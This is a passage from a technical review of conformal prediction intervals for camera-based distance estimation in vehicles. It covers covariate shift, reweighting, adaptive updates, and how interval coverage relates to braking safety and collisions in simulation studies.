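In the main comparison, scaled intervals also covered two or three percentage points fewer boxes. Smaller boxes usually overlap better with the true box, so some of the gain in overlap may come from lower coverage. The interval score is stronger evidence because it penalises misses as well as width. In the last row, both methods had equal coverage. All these coverage figures exceed the guarantee for whole boxes, which is 60% at α = 0.1 per coordinate and 80% at α = 0.05 (slightly lower in the two-step tests, which also allow for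 a wrong class set).

Most of the gain came from the detector's raw variances, although these were not well calibrated. Recalibrating them separately for each class and coordinate brought the total reduction in interval score to 25% on KITTI and 13% on each of the other two datasets. Using separate quantiles for each class lowered the interval score on KITTI by 3% for fixed intervals and 8% for scaled ones, but this test assumed that the true class was known. Some classes had far fewer than the roughly 1,000 calibration cases that Ries and colleagues cite as a recommended minimum.

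The results show that the variances help predict the size of box errors. The study reports average coverage but doesn't break it down by distance, occlusion or weather, so it doesn't show whether the intervals cover difficult objects as often as easy ones. The interval score can fall even when coverage of half-hidden pedestrians is low, if the intervals for easy cars improve enough.

The CODA test shows that fresh calibration data can restore coverage for a detector working outside its training conditions, but not that a width set on BDD would have kept its coverage on CODA. Ries and colleagues describe the test as an evaluation under distribution shift, and the detector had been trained on other images. However, they state that all their experiments split the data randomly into 80% for calibration and 20% for evaluation, which implies that they calibrated the CODA intervals on CODA predictions.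 The calibration and evaluation cases would then be practically exchangeable, so the theory would predict the observed coverage of 70% to 72%, which is close to the figures for BDD.

The study also does not settle whether scaling helps more or less on unfamiliar images. The gain in overlap was largest on CODA, but the reduction in interval score was larger on KITTI. The enlarged boxes fully contained a noticeably lower share of poorly located objects on CODA. Ries and colleagues take this as a sign that the quality of the variances depends on how well the detector performs on unfamiliar images.

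### Why no method can promise coverage for every input

Ideally, an interval would have 90% coverage for each image, not just on average. Vovk builds on a result from Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012) to prove that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. If a method has at least 1 − α coverage at every input for every possible distribution, then its interval must be infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α at almost every input that has zero probability of recurring exactly. Camera images are such inputs, because practically no two are identical.

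The proof rests on rare inputs about which the data contain no information. A numerical version goes as follows:

1. Suppose a method promises 90% coverage everywhere, and that for some kind of image it gives intervals shorter than 10 m with 20% of the datasets it might be built from.
2. Narrow down that kind of image until only one image in a million belongs to it. A dataset of 10,000 labelled images then has a 99% chance of containing none.
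3. Imagine a second world that is identical except that, for these rare images, the true distances are spread evenly over 1,000 m. The dataset would almost always look the same in both worlds, so the method would still give the short intervals about 19% of the time.
4. In the second world, a 10 m interval contains at most 1% of the true distances for these images. The method therefore misses about 19% of them, although it promised to miss no more than 10%.

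The same argument works for any finite length, because we can make the imagined spread as large as necessary. A method can still achieve the promised coverage in a useless way, for example by reporting the whole number line 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. On a real road, distances have an upper limit, so an "infinite" interval would in practice cover the whole range of possible distances.

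The result depends on allowing every possible distribution, including ones in which distances become highly unpredictable for one rare kind of image. Assumptions that exclude such cases make coverage at individual inputs possible. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) shows that even a fixed interval approaches the correct coverage at almost every input if the noise is independent of the input and the model approaches the true mean as the amount of data grows. Scaling relies on a weaker assumption, that the errors have the same distribution after division by u(x). If this holds, coverage is the same for every image, but no calibration set is enough to prove that it holds.

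### Guarantees for groups

A weaker guarantee would be 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases, however the group is chosen. A crude way to achieve this is to raise overall coverage to 99%. By the α/w limit given earlier, the miscoverage rate in any such group is then at most 10%, but the intervals become much wider.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) prove in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no method can guarantee 90% coverage in every group containing at least 10% of inputs, for all distributions, with intervals much narrower than those of the crude method, which raises overall coverage to 99%. When no single input has positive probability, the intervals of any method with this guarantee must on average be at least nine tenths as wide as the shortest ones with 99% overall coverage. If groups can be as small as 1%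 of inputs, the crude method needs 99.9% overall coverage, which doubles the width of a 90% interval even if the noise is Gaussian and has the same variance everywhere.

Useful guarantees remain possible for a limited list of groups. If the groups overlap, Barber and colleagues compute a quantile for every sufficiently large group that contains the new input and use the largest quantile, with a slight adjustment for sample size. A distant car in rain would get the wider of the intervals for distant objects and for rain. This preserves the guarantee for both groups, but it may give unnecessarily wide intervals to inputs that belong to many groups.

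The list of groups can't be too rich. One natural list contains every group of images within some distance of a given image, so that each input is judged by similar images. Barber and colleagues show that this list is no better than the crude method when each image consists of at least 2n + 1 numbers, where n is the number of labelled images. For raw images with a million pixel values, that rules it out for any dataset smaller than about 500,000 images. Summarising each image with a few numbers, such as predicted distance, brightness and contrast, makes the task much easier, but the guarantee then applies only to groups that those numbers can define.

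*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists another approach, which replaces groups with weights. It requires that

E[ h(x) · ( 1{y ∈ C(x)} − (1 − α) ) ] = 0

for chosen functions h, where 1{…} equals 1 if the interval contains the true value and 0 otherwise. With h(x) = 1, this is ordinary average coverage. If h(x) is 1 in fog and 0 elsewhere, it is coverage in fog. Letting h(x) be the predicted distance rules out failures that become steadily more common with distance, without dividing the distances into ranges.

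### Noise that varies and inputs that are new

All these methods address noise that varies between inputs, and a correct u(x) also protects against one kind of distribution shift. In the earlier motorway example, the fixed interval's coverage fell from 90% to 67% when the share of far objects rose from 10% to 50%. With correct scaling, each group has 90% coverage, so overall coverage stays at 90% when the mix of groups changes.

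Images from the moved camera may not look unusual, so σ(x) may stay the same even though the network overestimates every distance. If so, the scaled interval is as wide as the fixed one and has the same 74% coverage. An ensemble may not help either, because all its networks were trained on images taken at the old height and may make the same mistake.

Fog that doubles the noise lies between these cases. If the training images included enough fog, the network can learn to output twice the standard deviation, which keeps coverage at 90%. If they included none, training did not determine σ(x) for foggy images. The network might widen the interval because the image is blurred, or leave it almost unchanged.

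A learned variance can be wrong on unfamiliar inputs for the same reason as a learned distance, since both are outputs of a network fitted to the same images. For example, when distance is estimated from the height of a number plate's letters, the standard deviation of the noise grows with the square of the distance, from 0.77 m at 20 m to about 3.1 m at 40 m. Suppose a network is trained and calibrated only on cars up to 20 m away, and its σ(x) stays at 0.77 m for all cars beyond that. At 40 m its 90% interval is ±1.27 m, which covers only 32% of true distances even if the predictions are right on average. The calibration factor q cannot correct this because it is calculated only from cars within 20 m.

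The spread of an ensemble is more likely to grow in such conditions, because the training data no longer constrain the networks to make similar predictions. But no rule links how much the networks disagree to the size of the error on new inputs. In the image benchmark by Gustafsson and colleagues, calibrated intervals with varying widths also had less than 90% coverage on every real dataset.

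## Can intervals be corrected while the vehicle is in use?

If only the mix of inputs has changed, engineers can correct intervals while the vehicle is in use with unlabelled images from the new roads. If the same image now corresponds to a different distance, they need new measurements of the true distance, which reach a vehicle late and mostly for the easier objects. Without either kind of data, a vehicle can still detect some unfamiliar inputs, but it can't determine how wide their intervals should be.

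### Reweighting the old calibration cases

Besides measuring how covariate shift lowers coverage, Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a remedy, weighted conformal prediction. It gives more influence to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs. The weight of an input x is

w(x) = density of x among the new inputs / density of x among the old inputs.

The procedure changes the quantile recipe as follows:

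1. Compute the absolute residuals of the n calibration cases as before.
2. For a new input x, give calibration case i the share w(x_i) / (Σ w(x_j) + w(x)), where the sum runs over all calibration cases.
3. Assign the remaining share, w(x) / (Σ w(x_j) + w(x)), to an infinite residual, because the new residual is unknown.
4. Starting from the smallest residual, add up the shares until they reach 1 − α. The residual at that point is q.

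With equal weights, this is the ordinary quantile method. If the weights are correct and the relation between the input and the true value is unchanged, average coverage on the new inputs is at least 1 − α.

In the motorway example, the share of far objects rises from 10% to 50%. A near object then has a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and a far one a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. With 900 near and 100 far calibration cases, each group has a total weight of 500. Practically all near residuals are smaller than q, so they account for 500 of the roughly 900 units of weight needed. Reaching the remaining 400 or so takes 81 far cases, so q is the 81st smallest far residual, about 2.56 m.

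Average coverage rises from 67% back to 90%. But the interval still has practically the same width for every object, so it covers 80% of far objects and nearly all near ones. The weights correct for the new mix but not for unequal noise, and an engineer can correct for both by applying the same weights to scaled residuals.

Reweighting also makes the calibration set less informative. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is

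(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

which gives 360 for the 1,000 cases here. That would imply a standard deviation of realised coverage of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.95 for 1,000 equally weighted cases. A direct calculation gives about 2 points, because the far cases have the large weights and also account for all the failures.

Some guarantees for a single calibration set are much more conservative. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one rare kind of input becomes about 21 times as common and the rest hardly changes. In bounds that depend on the largest weight, 1,000 calibration cases then have an effective sample size of 48.

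### Estimating the weights

Engineers rarely know the two densities, but they can estimate the densities' ratio without labels by training a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives input x a probability p of being new, the weight of x is p / (1 − p), up to a constant that cancels in the shares.

This worked well in the test on aircraft wing sections, where coverage under the shift rose from 82.2% to 90.8% with the true weights and to 91.0% with estimated ones. However, those data have only five input variables, and the researchers created the shift using a simple formula that one of their classifiers could reproduce exactly. Another classifier, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

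Weights are much harder to estimate for images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, classify the trajectories of moving systems and estimate each weight from nearest neighbours. They summarise a trajectory as p numbers, measure its distance to the k-th nearest old case and to the k-th nearest new case, and raise the ratio of the two distances to the power p. With p = 10, a ratio of 2 gives a weight of 1,024. With p = 512, as in the image benchmark, a ratio of only 1.1 would give a weight of about 10²¹. Wang and colleagues limit their weights to a fixed range for stability and acknowledge that their sample from the new conditions may be small and biased.

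Engineers can use a simpler method if they know what has changed. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that when a shift acts through one simple variable, the weights can be computed from that variable alone. For the motorway, this variable could be whether the predicted range is near or far. This method assumes that far objects on the motorway look like far objects in the calibration set, and that the network sorts objects into the two groups as accurately on the motorway as in the calibration set.

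### Where reweighting fails

If the images from the lowered camera look ordinary, all the weights are close to 1. Coverage then stays at 74%, however many unlabelled images the engineer collects, because the weights depend only on the inputs.

Reweighting also fails for inputs outside the calibration data. If the calibration set contains no snow, reweighting its cases cannot show how large errors are in snow. The formula then gives an infinite interval. For a 90% interval, this happens when the new input's weight exceeds one ninth of the calibration cases' total weight. This is probably why reweighting gave no finite interval for 85% of the hard-shift cases in the engineering benchmark by Lawal and colleagues.

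An infinite interval isn't overconfident, but it gives the planner no information. Limiting the weights keeps these intervals finite but removes the coverage guarantee for the least familiar inputs.

### Can unlabelled images replace true values?

Recent work on correction without labels mostly concerns classification, where the output is a set of possible classes. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that unlabelled images generally can't determine the right threshold for each class if the shift can take any form.

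Suppose a classifier gives the class "cyclist" a high score in clear images and a low one in blurred images, and the vehicle then encounters many blurred shapes. They might all be posts, or half of them might be cyclists. The unlabelled images are the same in both cases, so a method without labels outputs the same prediction sets, however many images are available. Those sets either omit "cyclist" for many real cyclists in the second case or needlessly include it for many posts in the first. This limit does not apply if engineers have good reason to assume a particular kind of shift, such as covariate shift.

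Han and colleagues also tested networks that recognise human actions, using prediction sets calibrated for 90% coverage. Coverage was 92% with new camera views and 88% with new people, but only 50% on a dataset recorded with a different sensor. Calibrating a separate threshold for each class on the old data did not help with the new sensor, where at least one of the five classes had almost no coverage. No one could have predicted these results from the old thresholds alone.

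*Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data* (2025) avoids labelling by treating a classifier's own predictions as true labels. Applying this directly to a distance network would make every residual zero, so the interval would have no width.

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* compares several label-free corrections on images with altered appearance and added noise. The paper's own method keeps the predicted label when the classifier is confident and otherwise replaces it with a random one, which raises the threshold. The researchers choose the confidence cut-off using old labelled data. The table gives coverage for a target of 80%, with the average number of classes per set in brackets. Both datasets have ten classes.

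| Images | No correction | Predictions as labels | Some random labels | Scores rescaled by image-reconstruction error | True labels from new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, mild change | 72% (0.7) | 78% (0.8) | 90% (1.0) | 100% (8.2) | 80% (0.8) |
| Digits, strong change | 24% (0.4) | 33% (0.8) | 53% (2.3) | 97% (8.9) | 80% (5.5) |
| Objects, strong change | 30% (0.8) | 29% (0.8) | 78% (4.8) | 85% (5.8) | 80% (5.1) |

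The method with random labels came close to the target on objects but fell 27 points short on strongly altered digits. Without labels, an engineer could not have told the two cases apart. The reconstruction method exceeded the target each time, but on digits its sets contained more than eight of the ten possible answers.

Correia and Louizos also use their label-free bound, which relies on listing every possible answer, to correct the sets. The true class's unknown score must lie between the lowest and highest class scores. They choose calibration weights that minimize the resulting bound, but note that it can be loose without some knowledge of the shift.

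### A small labelled set from the new conditions

Measuring the true values for a few cases in the new conditions can provide information that unlabelled images lack. For a fixed distance interval, an engineer could label 29 independent new cases and use the largest residual as the half-width. The chance that all 29 residuals are below the new 90% quantile is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%, so the interval has at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence. It may be much wider than necessary, but more labels would allow a narrower one.

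Classification with many classes requires far more labelled cases. With 60 classes and the same coverage and confidence, the method of Han and colleagues needs at least 74 labelled cases per class, or 4,440 in total, before all its thresholds are finite. If some classes are rare, an engineer may have to label many more images to find enough examples of them.

In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use such labels to identify where an old classifier is unreliable. They train a second model on part of the new labelled data to predict whether the old classifier is right. With two classes, if the classifier chooses "tumour" and the second model gives it a 20% chance of being right, the corrected probabilities are 20% for "tumour" and 80% for "no tumour". They then use the rest of the new data to set the threshold,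 which guarantees average coverage.

They tested the method with 200 to 2,000 labelled images of tissue, 90% from the hospital that supplied the training images and 10% from another. All the methods used the new labels for calibration and reached 90% coverage on average. Ordinary conformal prediction still had low coverage on images where the old classifier was unreliable. The audited version improved coverage on those images with prediction sets of similar size, while retraining the classifier produced larger sets.

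The second model may perform poorly when labels are very scarce, and splitting the labels leaves fewer for each task. The study covers only classification, but a distance network could use the same idea. The second model would predict the size of the error, and that prediction would serve as u(x) for scaling.

### Adjusting the width after each true value

If true values keep arriving, the width can follow the errors without any assumption about the kind of shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α in the quantile recipe with a value α(t) that changes after every case:

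α(t+1) = α(t) + γ (α − err(t)).

Here err(t) is 1 if the true value lay outside the interval and 0 if it lay inside, and γ is a step size. A failure lowers α(t), which widens the next interval. With α = 0.1, it takes nine successes to offset one failure. If α(t) falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite.

The table shows seven cases from the example with Gaussian errors and a standard deviation of 1.8 m. To allow comparison, the same true values fall outside the intervals under both step sizes.

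| Case | True value | α(t), γ = 0.005 | Half-width | α(t), γ = 0.05 | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside | 0.1000 | 2.96 m | 0.100 | 2.96 m |
| 2 | Outside | 0.0955 | 3.00 m | 0.055 | 3.45 m |
| 3 | Inside | 0.0910 | 3.04 m | 0.010 | 4.64 m |
| 4 | Inside | 0.0915 | 3.04 m | 0.015 | 4.38 m |
| 5 | Outside | 0.0920 | 3.03 m | 0.020 | 4.19 m |
| 6 | Inside | 0.0875 | 3.08 m | −0.025 | Infinite |
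| 7 | Inside | 0.0880 | 3.07 m | −0.020 | Infinite |

Gibbs and Candès use γ = 0.005 in their experiments. The smaller step reacts slowly, while the larger one makes the widths erratic.

Whatever the data, the miscoverage rate over the first T cases satisfies

| miscoverage rate − α | ≤ ( max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ ) / (Tγ).

The proof relies on the fact that infinite intervals never miss. Once α(t) is below zero, it can only rise, so it never drops below −γ. Similarly, it never exceeds 1 + γ. Summing the updates then limits how far the total number of failures can differ from αT.

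With γ = 0.005, the limit is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 points after 10,000. With γ = 0.05, it is 1.9 points after 1,000. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it concerns only average coverage over the whole stream of data. All the failures could still occur in fog, as they could under the usual guarantee.

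Failures can also cluster before the intervals widen enough. If fog doubles the noise and the engineer keeps using the old calibration residuals, α(t) has to fall to 0.001 to restore 90% coverage. With γ = 0.005, α(t) takes about 85 cases on average just to fall from 0.1 to 0.01. In about 27 of those cases, the true value lies outside its interval, compared with the eight or nine expected at 90% coverage.

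If the fog persists, long-run coverage returns to 90%. But when α(t) is near 0.001, a single failure pushes it below zero, which makes the next interval infinite. In this example, about three in ten intervals are infinite, and the finite ones cover only about 86% of true values. Replacing old residuals with recent ones reduces this problem, and Gibbs and Candès do so in their test on share prices.

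In that test, they predicted how strongly 12 shares would fluctuate from day to day. Coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90% for all 12 with the adaptive method, but strayed far from 90% for several with a constant α, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method worked much better when they divided each error by the predicted fluctuation than when they used raw errors. This is a reason to combine the update with scaled intervals in a vehicle.

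### Where could a vehicle get true values?

Gibbs and Candès assume that the true value arrives after every prediction, and they leave delayed or batched values as an open problem. A vehicle has three plausible sources of true values, and each is late, incomplete or imperfect.

A vehicle can check an earlier distance estimate by measuring the same object again from closer. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s estimates the distance to a parked car 45 m ahead. After 1.5 seconds it has moved 30 m, so the car is only 15 m away and easier to measure. Adding 30 m to the new estimate gives a reference value for the old one. At 30 images a second, 45 more images arrive before the vehicle can check its estimate from the first.

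The second estimate may share the first one's bias. Suppose a lowered camera overestimates every distance by 4%. It places a stationary car at 46.8 m when the true distance is 45 m, and at 15.6 m after the vehicle has driven 30 m closer. Adding those 30 m to the second estimate gives a reference of 45.6 m, so the first estimate's error appears to be 1.2 m instead of 1.8 m. If the other car is moving, the calculation also requires the distance that car has travelled. Objects that turn off the road or disappear from view before the second estimate provide no reference.

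Another sensor, such as radar or lidar, can measure the distance almost immediately, and its errors may have different causes. But fog or spray can affect several sensors at once, and distant objects may return no usable signal. When reference measurements are missing for some objects, the adaptive method can reduce coverage. Suppose only near objects provide true values in the near-and-far example. The update then adjusts the half-width toward 90% coverage of near objects, narrowing it from 1.01 m to 0.82 m. Coverage of far objects falls from 39% to 32%, and average coverage falls from 90% to 84%.

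People or larger networks can label stored images with more time than the vehicle has and with access to later frames. This may take days or weeks, so the labels arrive too late to correct intervals in the fog where the images were recorded, but they can be used for a new calibration. If vehicles upload only emergency braking and other unusual events, the residuals will not represent ordinary driving.

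*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) presents a method for deciding which automatic labels to keep in image classification. It uses a small human-labeled subset of the dataset to hold the expected share of wrong labels among those kept below a chosen level. The guarantee assumes that this subset comes from the same distribution as the rest of the dataset, so it does not cover a distribution shift between them.

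Knowing the true value at an intermediate step can also help locate a fault. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling*, split the error of a two-stage system into a part from each stage and adjust the interval for each part. The number-plate method also has two stages. It measures the letter height in pixels, then converts that height to a distance. At 20 m, the correct height is 13 pixels. If the first stage measures 12.5, the estimate is 20.8 m, and substituting the correct height removes the error. If a change in the lens has made the letters 5% taller in the image, the estimate is about 19 m even when the height is measured correctly, so the fault is in the conversion. Zhang and colleagues tested their approach on simulated, supply-chain and share-price data, not on vehicles.

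### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

When a vehicle has no true values and the kind of shift is unknown, it can still compare each image with its training data. For the most unfamiliar images, it can widen the interval or output none.

Suppose coverage is 50% on a new kind of image that makes up 10% of the total, and 90% on the rest, for an average of 86%. A detector rejects 60% of the new images and 5% of the familiar ones. Coverage among accepted images is then about 88%, but 10.5% of all images have no interval. Coverage on the accepted new images is still 50%, unless the detector rejects those whose intervals are most likely to miss. In the image benchmark by Gustafsson and colleagues, withholding intervals from rejected images didn't restore 90% coverage on any real-world dataset.

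Widening the interval when an input is unfamiliar still leaves the vehicle with an interval to use, but knowing that the input is unfamiliar isn't enough to determine the right width. Doubling the width is enough if the noise has doubled, but if the noise has quadrupled, the doubled 90% interval covers only 59% of true values.

A change in the predicted distances over whole drives, like the one on the motorway, is a reason to collect labels, but it doesn't show whether coverage has fallen.

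If nobody detects the shift, the vehicle keeps planning with intervals that look normal, as it would after the camera moved in the earlier example.

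## What does a true value outside its interval mean for a vehicle's safety?

A true distance outside its interval leads to a collision only if the object is nearer than the interval's lower end, the planner has left too little margin for the error, and later estimates do not correct it in time. The miscoverage rate therefore does not measure how often a vehicle collides. In one simulation study, a small vehicle never hit an obstacle, although about four in five of its distance intervals missed the true value.

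### One braking decision

Suppose a vehicle approaches a stationary car at 20 m/s (72 km/h). With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², it needs

stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 43.3 m.

The network estimates that the car is 45 m away. The fixed interval from the near-and-far example, ±1.01 m, runs from 44.0 m to 46.0 m. According to this interval, the vehicle can stop with 0.7 m to spare.

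However, the car is a far object, and errors on far objects have a standard deviation of 2 m. If the true distance scatters around the estimate by that much, the chance that the car is nearer than 43.3 m is P(Z < −0.83), or about 20%. A correct 90% interval would run from 41.7 m to 48.3 m. Its lower end is below the stopping distance, which would justify braking at once.

If the planner brakes as soon as the lower end of the interval reaches 43.3 m, it starts at an estimated distance of 44.3 m with the fixed interval and 46.6 m with the correct one. At 20 m/s, the correct interval makes the vehicle brake only 0.11 s earlier, but this reduces the chance of braking too late from 31% to 5%. These percentages are the shares of far objects that lie nearer than the lower end of each interval.

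### Which side, and how much room

If the vehicle starts braking x metres too late, it hits the car at a speed of √(2ax). A shortfall of 0.5 m gives an impact at 2.4 m/s, and one of 2 m gives an impact at 4.9 m/s, or 18 km/h. Even a small shortfall matters because a braking vehicle loses more speed per metre as it slows. If the car is beyond the upper end of the interval, the vehicle only brakes early. A driver behind may not react in time, but braking a tenth of a second early adds little to that risk.

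Whether a true value is dangerous above its interval, below it, or on both sides depends on the quantity, so engineers have to decide which side matters for each output. The distance to a car ahead is dangerous when it falls below the interval. The speed at which the gap is closing is dangerous when it falls above the interval, because a planner that underestimates this speed brakes too late. For a steering angle on a narrow road, both sides are dangerous.

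Many coverage failures have no consequences. At 10 m/s, the vehicle needs only 13.3 m to stop, so a 4 m error in the estimated distance to a car 45 m away makes no difference to braking, even though the true distance falls outside even the correct 90% interval. The error still raises the miscoverage rate as much as it would at 20 m/s.

The planner also has to account for uncertainty about what the vehicle itself can do, which an accurate interval for the distance to another car does not cover. If the vehicle brakes at 5.5 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², the stopping distance grows by 3.0 m, almost as much as the half-width of the correct interval. In the lane changes that Schubert and colleagues simulated, the largest sideways deviation from the planned path ranged from under 2 cm to 1.79 m.

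### The same failure in frame after frame

A camera that takes 30 images a second provides ten more estimates within a third of a second. If each interval has a 10% chance of missing the true distance and the misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. One bad estimate would then hardly matter, because the next few images would almost certainly correct it.

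The failures may instead have one cause. Suppose the miscoverage rate is 10% because one vehicle in ten has a misaligned camera that makes all its intervals fail. Then the chance that a randomly chosen vehicle has ten successive failures is also 10%. The miscoverage rate is the same as when failures are independent, but waiting for more images doesn't help.

Most real cases lie between these extremes, and a planner that treats them as independent can turn good intervals into overconfident ones. Vehicles usually combine successive estimates to reduce noise. If k estimates each have an error variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

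σ² ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/k ).

With σ = 2 m and ten independent errors, the average has a standard deviation of 0.63 m, which gives a 90% interval of ±1.04 m. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation is 1.81 m and the correct interval is ±2.98 m. If the software assumes independence, its ±1.04 m interval covers only 43% of true distances, even though the intervals for individual frames were correct. Developers therefore need to measure coverage again for the combined estimate that the planner uses.

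### From distance to closing speed

A planner following another car needs to know both the gap and how fast it is changing. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky, 2025) describes a controller that gets both from camera images. Three networks estimate the gap and its variance, and calibration on 10,000 image pairs scales the interval from their combined estimate. The controller then calculates how fast the gap is changing from two successive estimates and chooses an acceleration that keeps the whole range of possible gaps above a safe minimum for the next three seconds.

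Distance errors grow during planning. Suppose two gap estimates, taken one second apart, each have an interval with a half-width of w metres. The closing speed is calculated from their difference, so its half-width is 2w metres per second. Over three seconds this adds 6w metres to the uncertainty in the gap, for a total half-width of 7w. The predicted gap would be uncertain by ±7 m with the fixed interval from the braking example, and by ±23 m with the correct one. An interval that is too narrow for the distance therefore makes the predicted gap look far more certain than it is.

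When errors are correlated between frames, averaging does less to reduce the distance error, but the closing speed is more accurate because it is calculated from the difference between two distance estimates. If two estimates taken one second apart are both 2 m too long, the errors cancel and the closing speed is right. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2 m, the error in the closing speed has a standard deviation of 2.8 m/s. Independent noise can therefore ruin the speed estimate even when averaging easily removes it from the distance.

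Li and colleagues prove that the gap stays within the predicted range over the whole three seconds with a probability of at least 1 − 2α. The α is doubled because either distance interval can fail, as in the Bonferroni correction. With 90% intervals, the bound guarantees only 80%. It holds only if calibration and driving images are exchangeable and the car ahead keeps a constant speed. If that car brakes at 6 m/s² for three seconds, it ends up 27 m closer than predicted. The controller recalculates every tenth of a second and can react to such braking, but the bound does not cover it.

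A later version of the controller chooses a new interval width each time, balancing the widest interval that still permits a safe acceleration against comfort and speed. If no interval of positive width permits a safe acceleration, the vehicle brakes as hard as it can. The controller uses the coverage of the chosen interval to report a lower limit on safety. For example, if the chosen width would have contained 9,500 of the 10,000 calibration values, α is about 5% and the reported limit is about 90%. However, the conformal guarantee is an average for a level fixed in advance. When the current image influences the level, the reported figure is not a reliable probability of safety at that moment.

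The researchers tested the system in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the run they describe, the vehicle began too close to the car ahead, braked hard and regained a safe gap after two seconds, then slowed down when the other car did. The training data covered only one map, one model of car and clear weather at noon. In rain and at night, the intervals became wider, as they should, but the study does not report how many true distances they contained or any collision rates. The images are also small, and the car ahead shrinks to a dark pixel beyond about 20 m. At 20 m/s, a vehicle needs 33 m to stop even with no reaction time, so avoiding a stationary car would depend on distance estimates made when the car is hardly visible.

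### Collisions and coverage in simulation

Yun and Azizan (2025) report both collisions and coverage in *ATOM-CBF*. They simulated a small racing vehicle with a laser scanner and used a network to estimate the distance and bearing of a single obstacle. They trained the network on round obstacles with a radius of 0.1 to 0.5 m and tested it on squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m.

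The vehicle's main controller drove straight towards a goal behind the obstacle. A safety filter changed its commands as little as possible to keep

h = |bearing| − arcsin(r / d)

above zero, where d is the distance to the obstacle and r the radius of a circle around it. The second term is half the angle that the circle fills as seen from the vehicle, so h is positive when the vehicle isn't pointing at it.

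One version of the filter used the network's estimates as if they were exact. The other two added a margin for error, which Yun and Azizan computed in four steps:

1. Give every calibration scan a score for how unfamiliar it is to the network.
2. Remove scans whose score is more than one standard deviation from the mean.
3. Divide each remaining error by its score, and keep the largest ratio for distance and the largest for bearing.
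4. For a new scan, multiply both ratios by its score and combine the results into a single margin.

This resembles a scaled interval that uses the maximum instead of the 90% quantile. One version took its score from SCOD, a method that compares a new input with a stored summary of how the training data constrained the network. The other took its score from the disagreement among five networks. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs per column.

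| Result | No margin, familiar circles | No margin, unfamiliar shapes | SCOD margin, unfamiliar shapes | Ensemble margin, unfamiliar shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 100% | 63.6% | 96.1% | 33.7% |
| Got stuck | 0% | 18.4% | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Collided | 0% | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |
| True distances inside the interval | – | – | 20.58% | 70.27% |
| True bearings inside the interval | – | – | 54.35% | 99.99% |

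The SCOD and ensemble margins both prevented every collision, although the SCOD intervals contained only a fifth of the true distances. The ensemble's intervals contained far more, but with its margin the vehicle got stuck in two thirds of the runs and rarely reached its goal. A comparison based on coverage alone would still have favored the ensemble.

The formula for h suggests one reason distance coverage mattered so little. An obstacle with a 1 m radius fills 11.5° on either side of its centre at 5 m, and 9.6° at 6 m. Overestimating the distance by 1 m therefore changes h by only about 2°, whereas a 5° bearing error changes h by the full 5°. The effect of a distance error grows as the vehicle gets closer.

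The filter also used a much larger margin than the bearing intervals alone would give. On unfamiliar shapes, the average SCOD score was roughly 2.5 times its usual value, which gives intervals of about ±0.4 m for distance and ±11° for bearing. The combined margin adds the two as if metres and radians were the same unit. With the study's controller settings, this margin reduces h by at least 25°, so the vehicle kept well clear of the obstacle even when the true distance and bearing were both outside their intervals.

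The same calculation helps explain why the other vehicle got stuck. The ensemble's scores on unfamiliar shapes were often ten or more times their usual values. A tenfold score gives a margin of about 115°, which the vehicle can satisfy only by turning away from the obstacle. The ensemble detected unfamiliar scans more reliably than SCOD, but this did not make its margin more appropriate. It gave an unfamiliar scan a higher score than a familiar one in 99.7% of comparisons, against 95.6% for SCOD.

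Yun and Azizan also varied the second step, which removes unusual calibration scans. When they kept nearly all the scans, a few with low scores and fairly large errors more than doubled the SCOD ratio for distance. Distance coverage rose from 20.58% to 57.25%, and there were still no collisions, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96.1% to 28.3%.

A second experiment used a simulated walking robot with a camera. Its network was trained to locate a sphere in high-contrast scenes, then tested on a cube in a washed-out scene that imitated dense fog. Without a margin, the robot collided in 2 of 100 familiar trials and 97 of 100 unfamiliar ones. With either margin, it never collided. The main controller was set up to steer the robot into the obstacle, and the robot had no goal to reach, so this test doesn't show how much the margins would have hindered useful work.

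None of these comparisons tests a fixed interval, because the baseline had no margin. On familiar scans, the SCOD rule gives an average margin of about 10° in h. A fixed margin of that size might have prevented none, some or all of the 18% of collisions. A fixed margin of 25° might have worked as well as the adaptive one, but nobody could have chosen it from familiar scans alone. If the runs are independent, zero collisions in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true collision rate of up to 0.3%, and zero in 100 with a rate of up to 3%.

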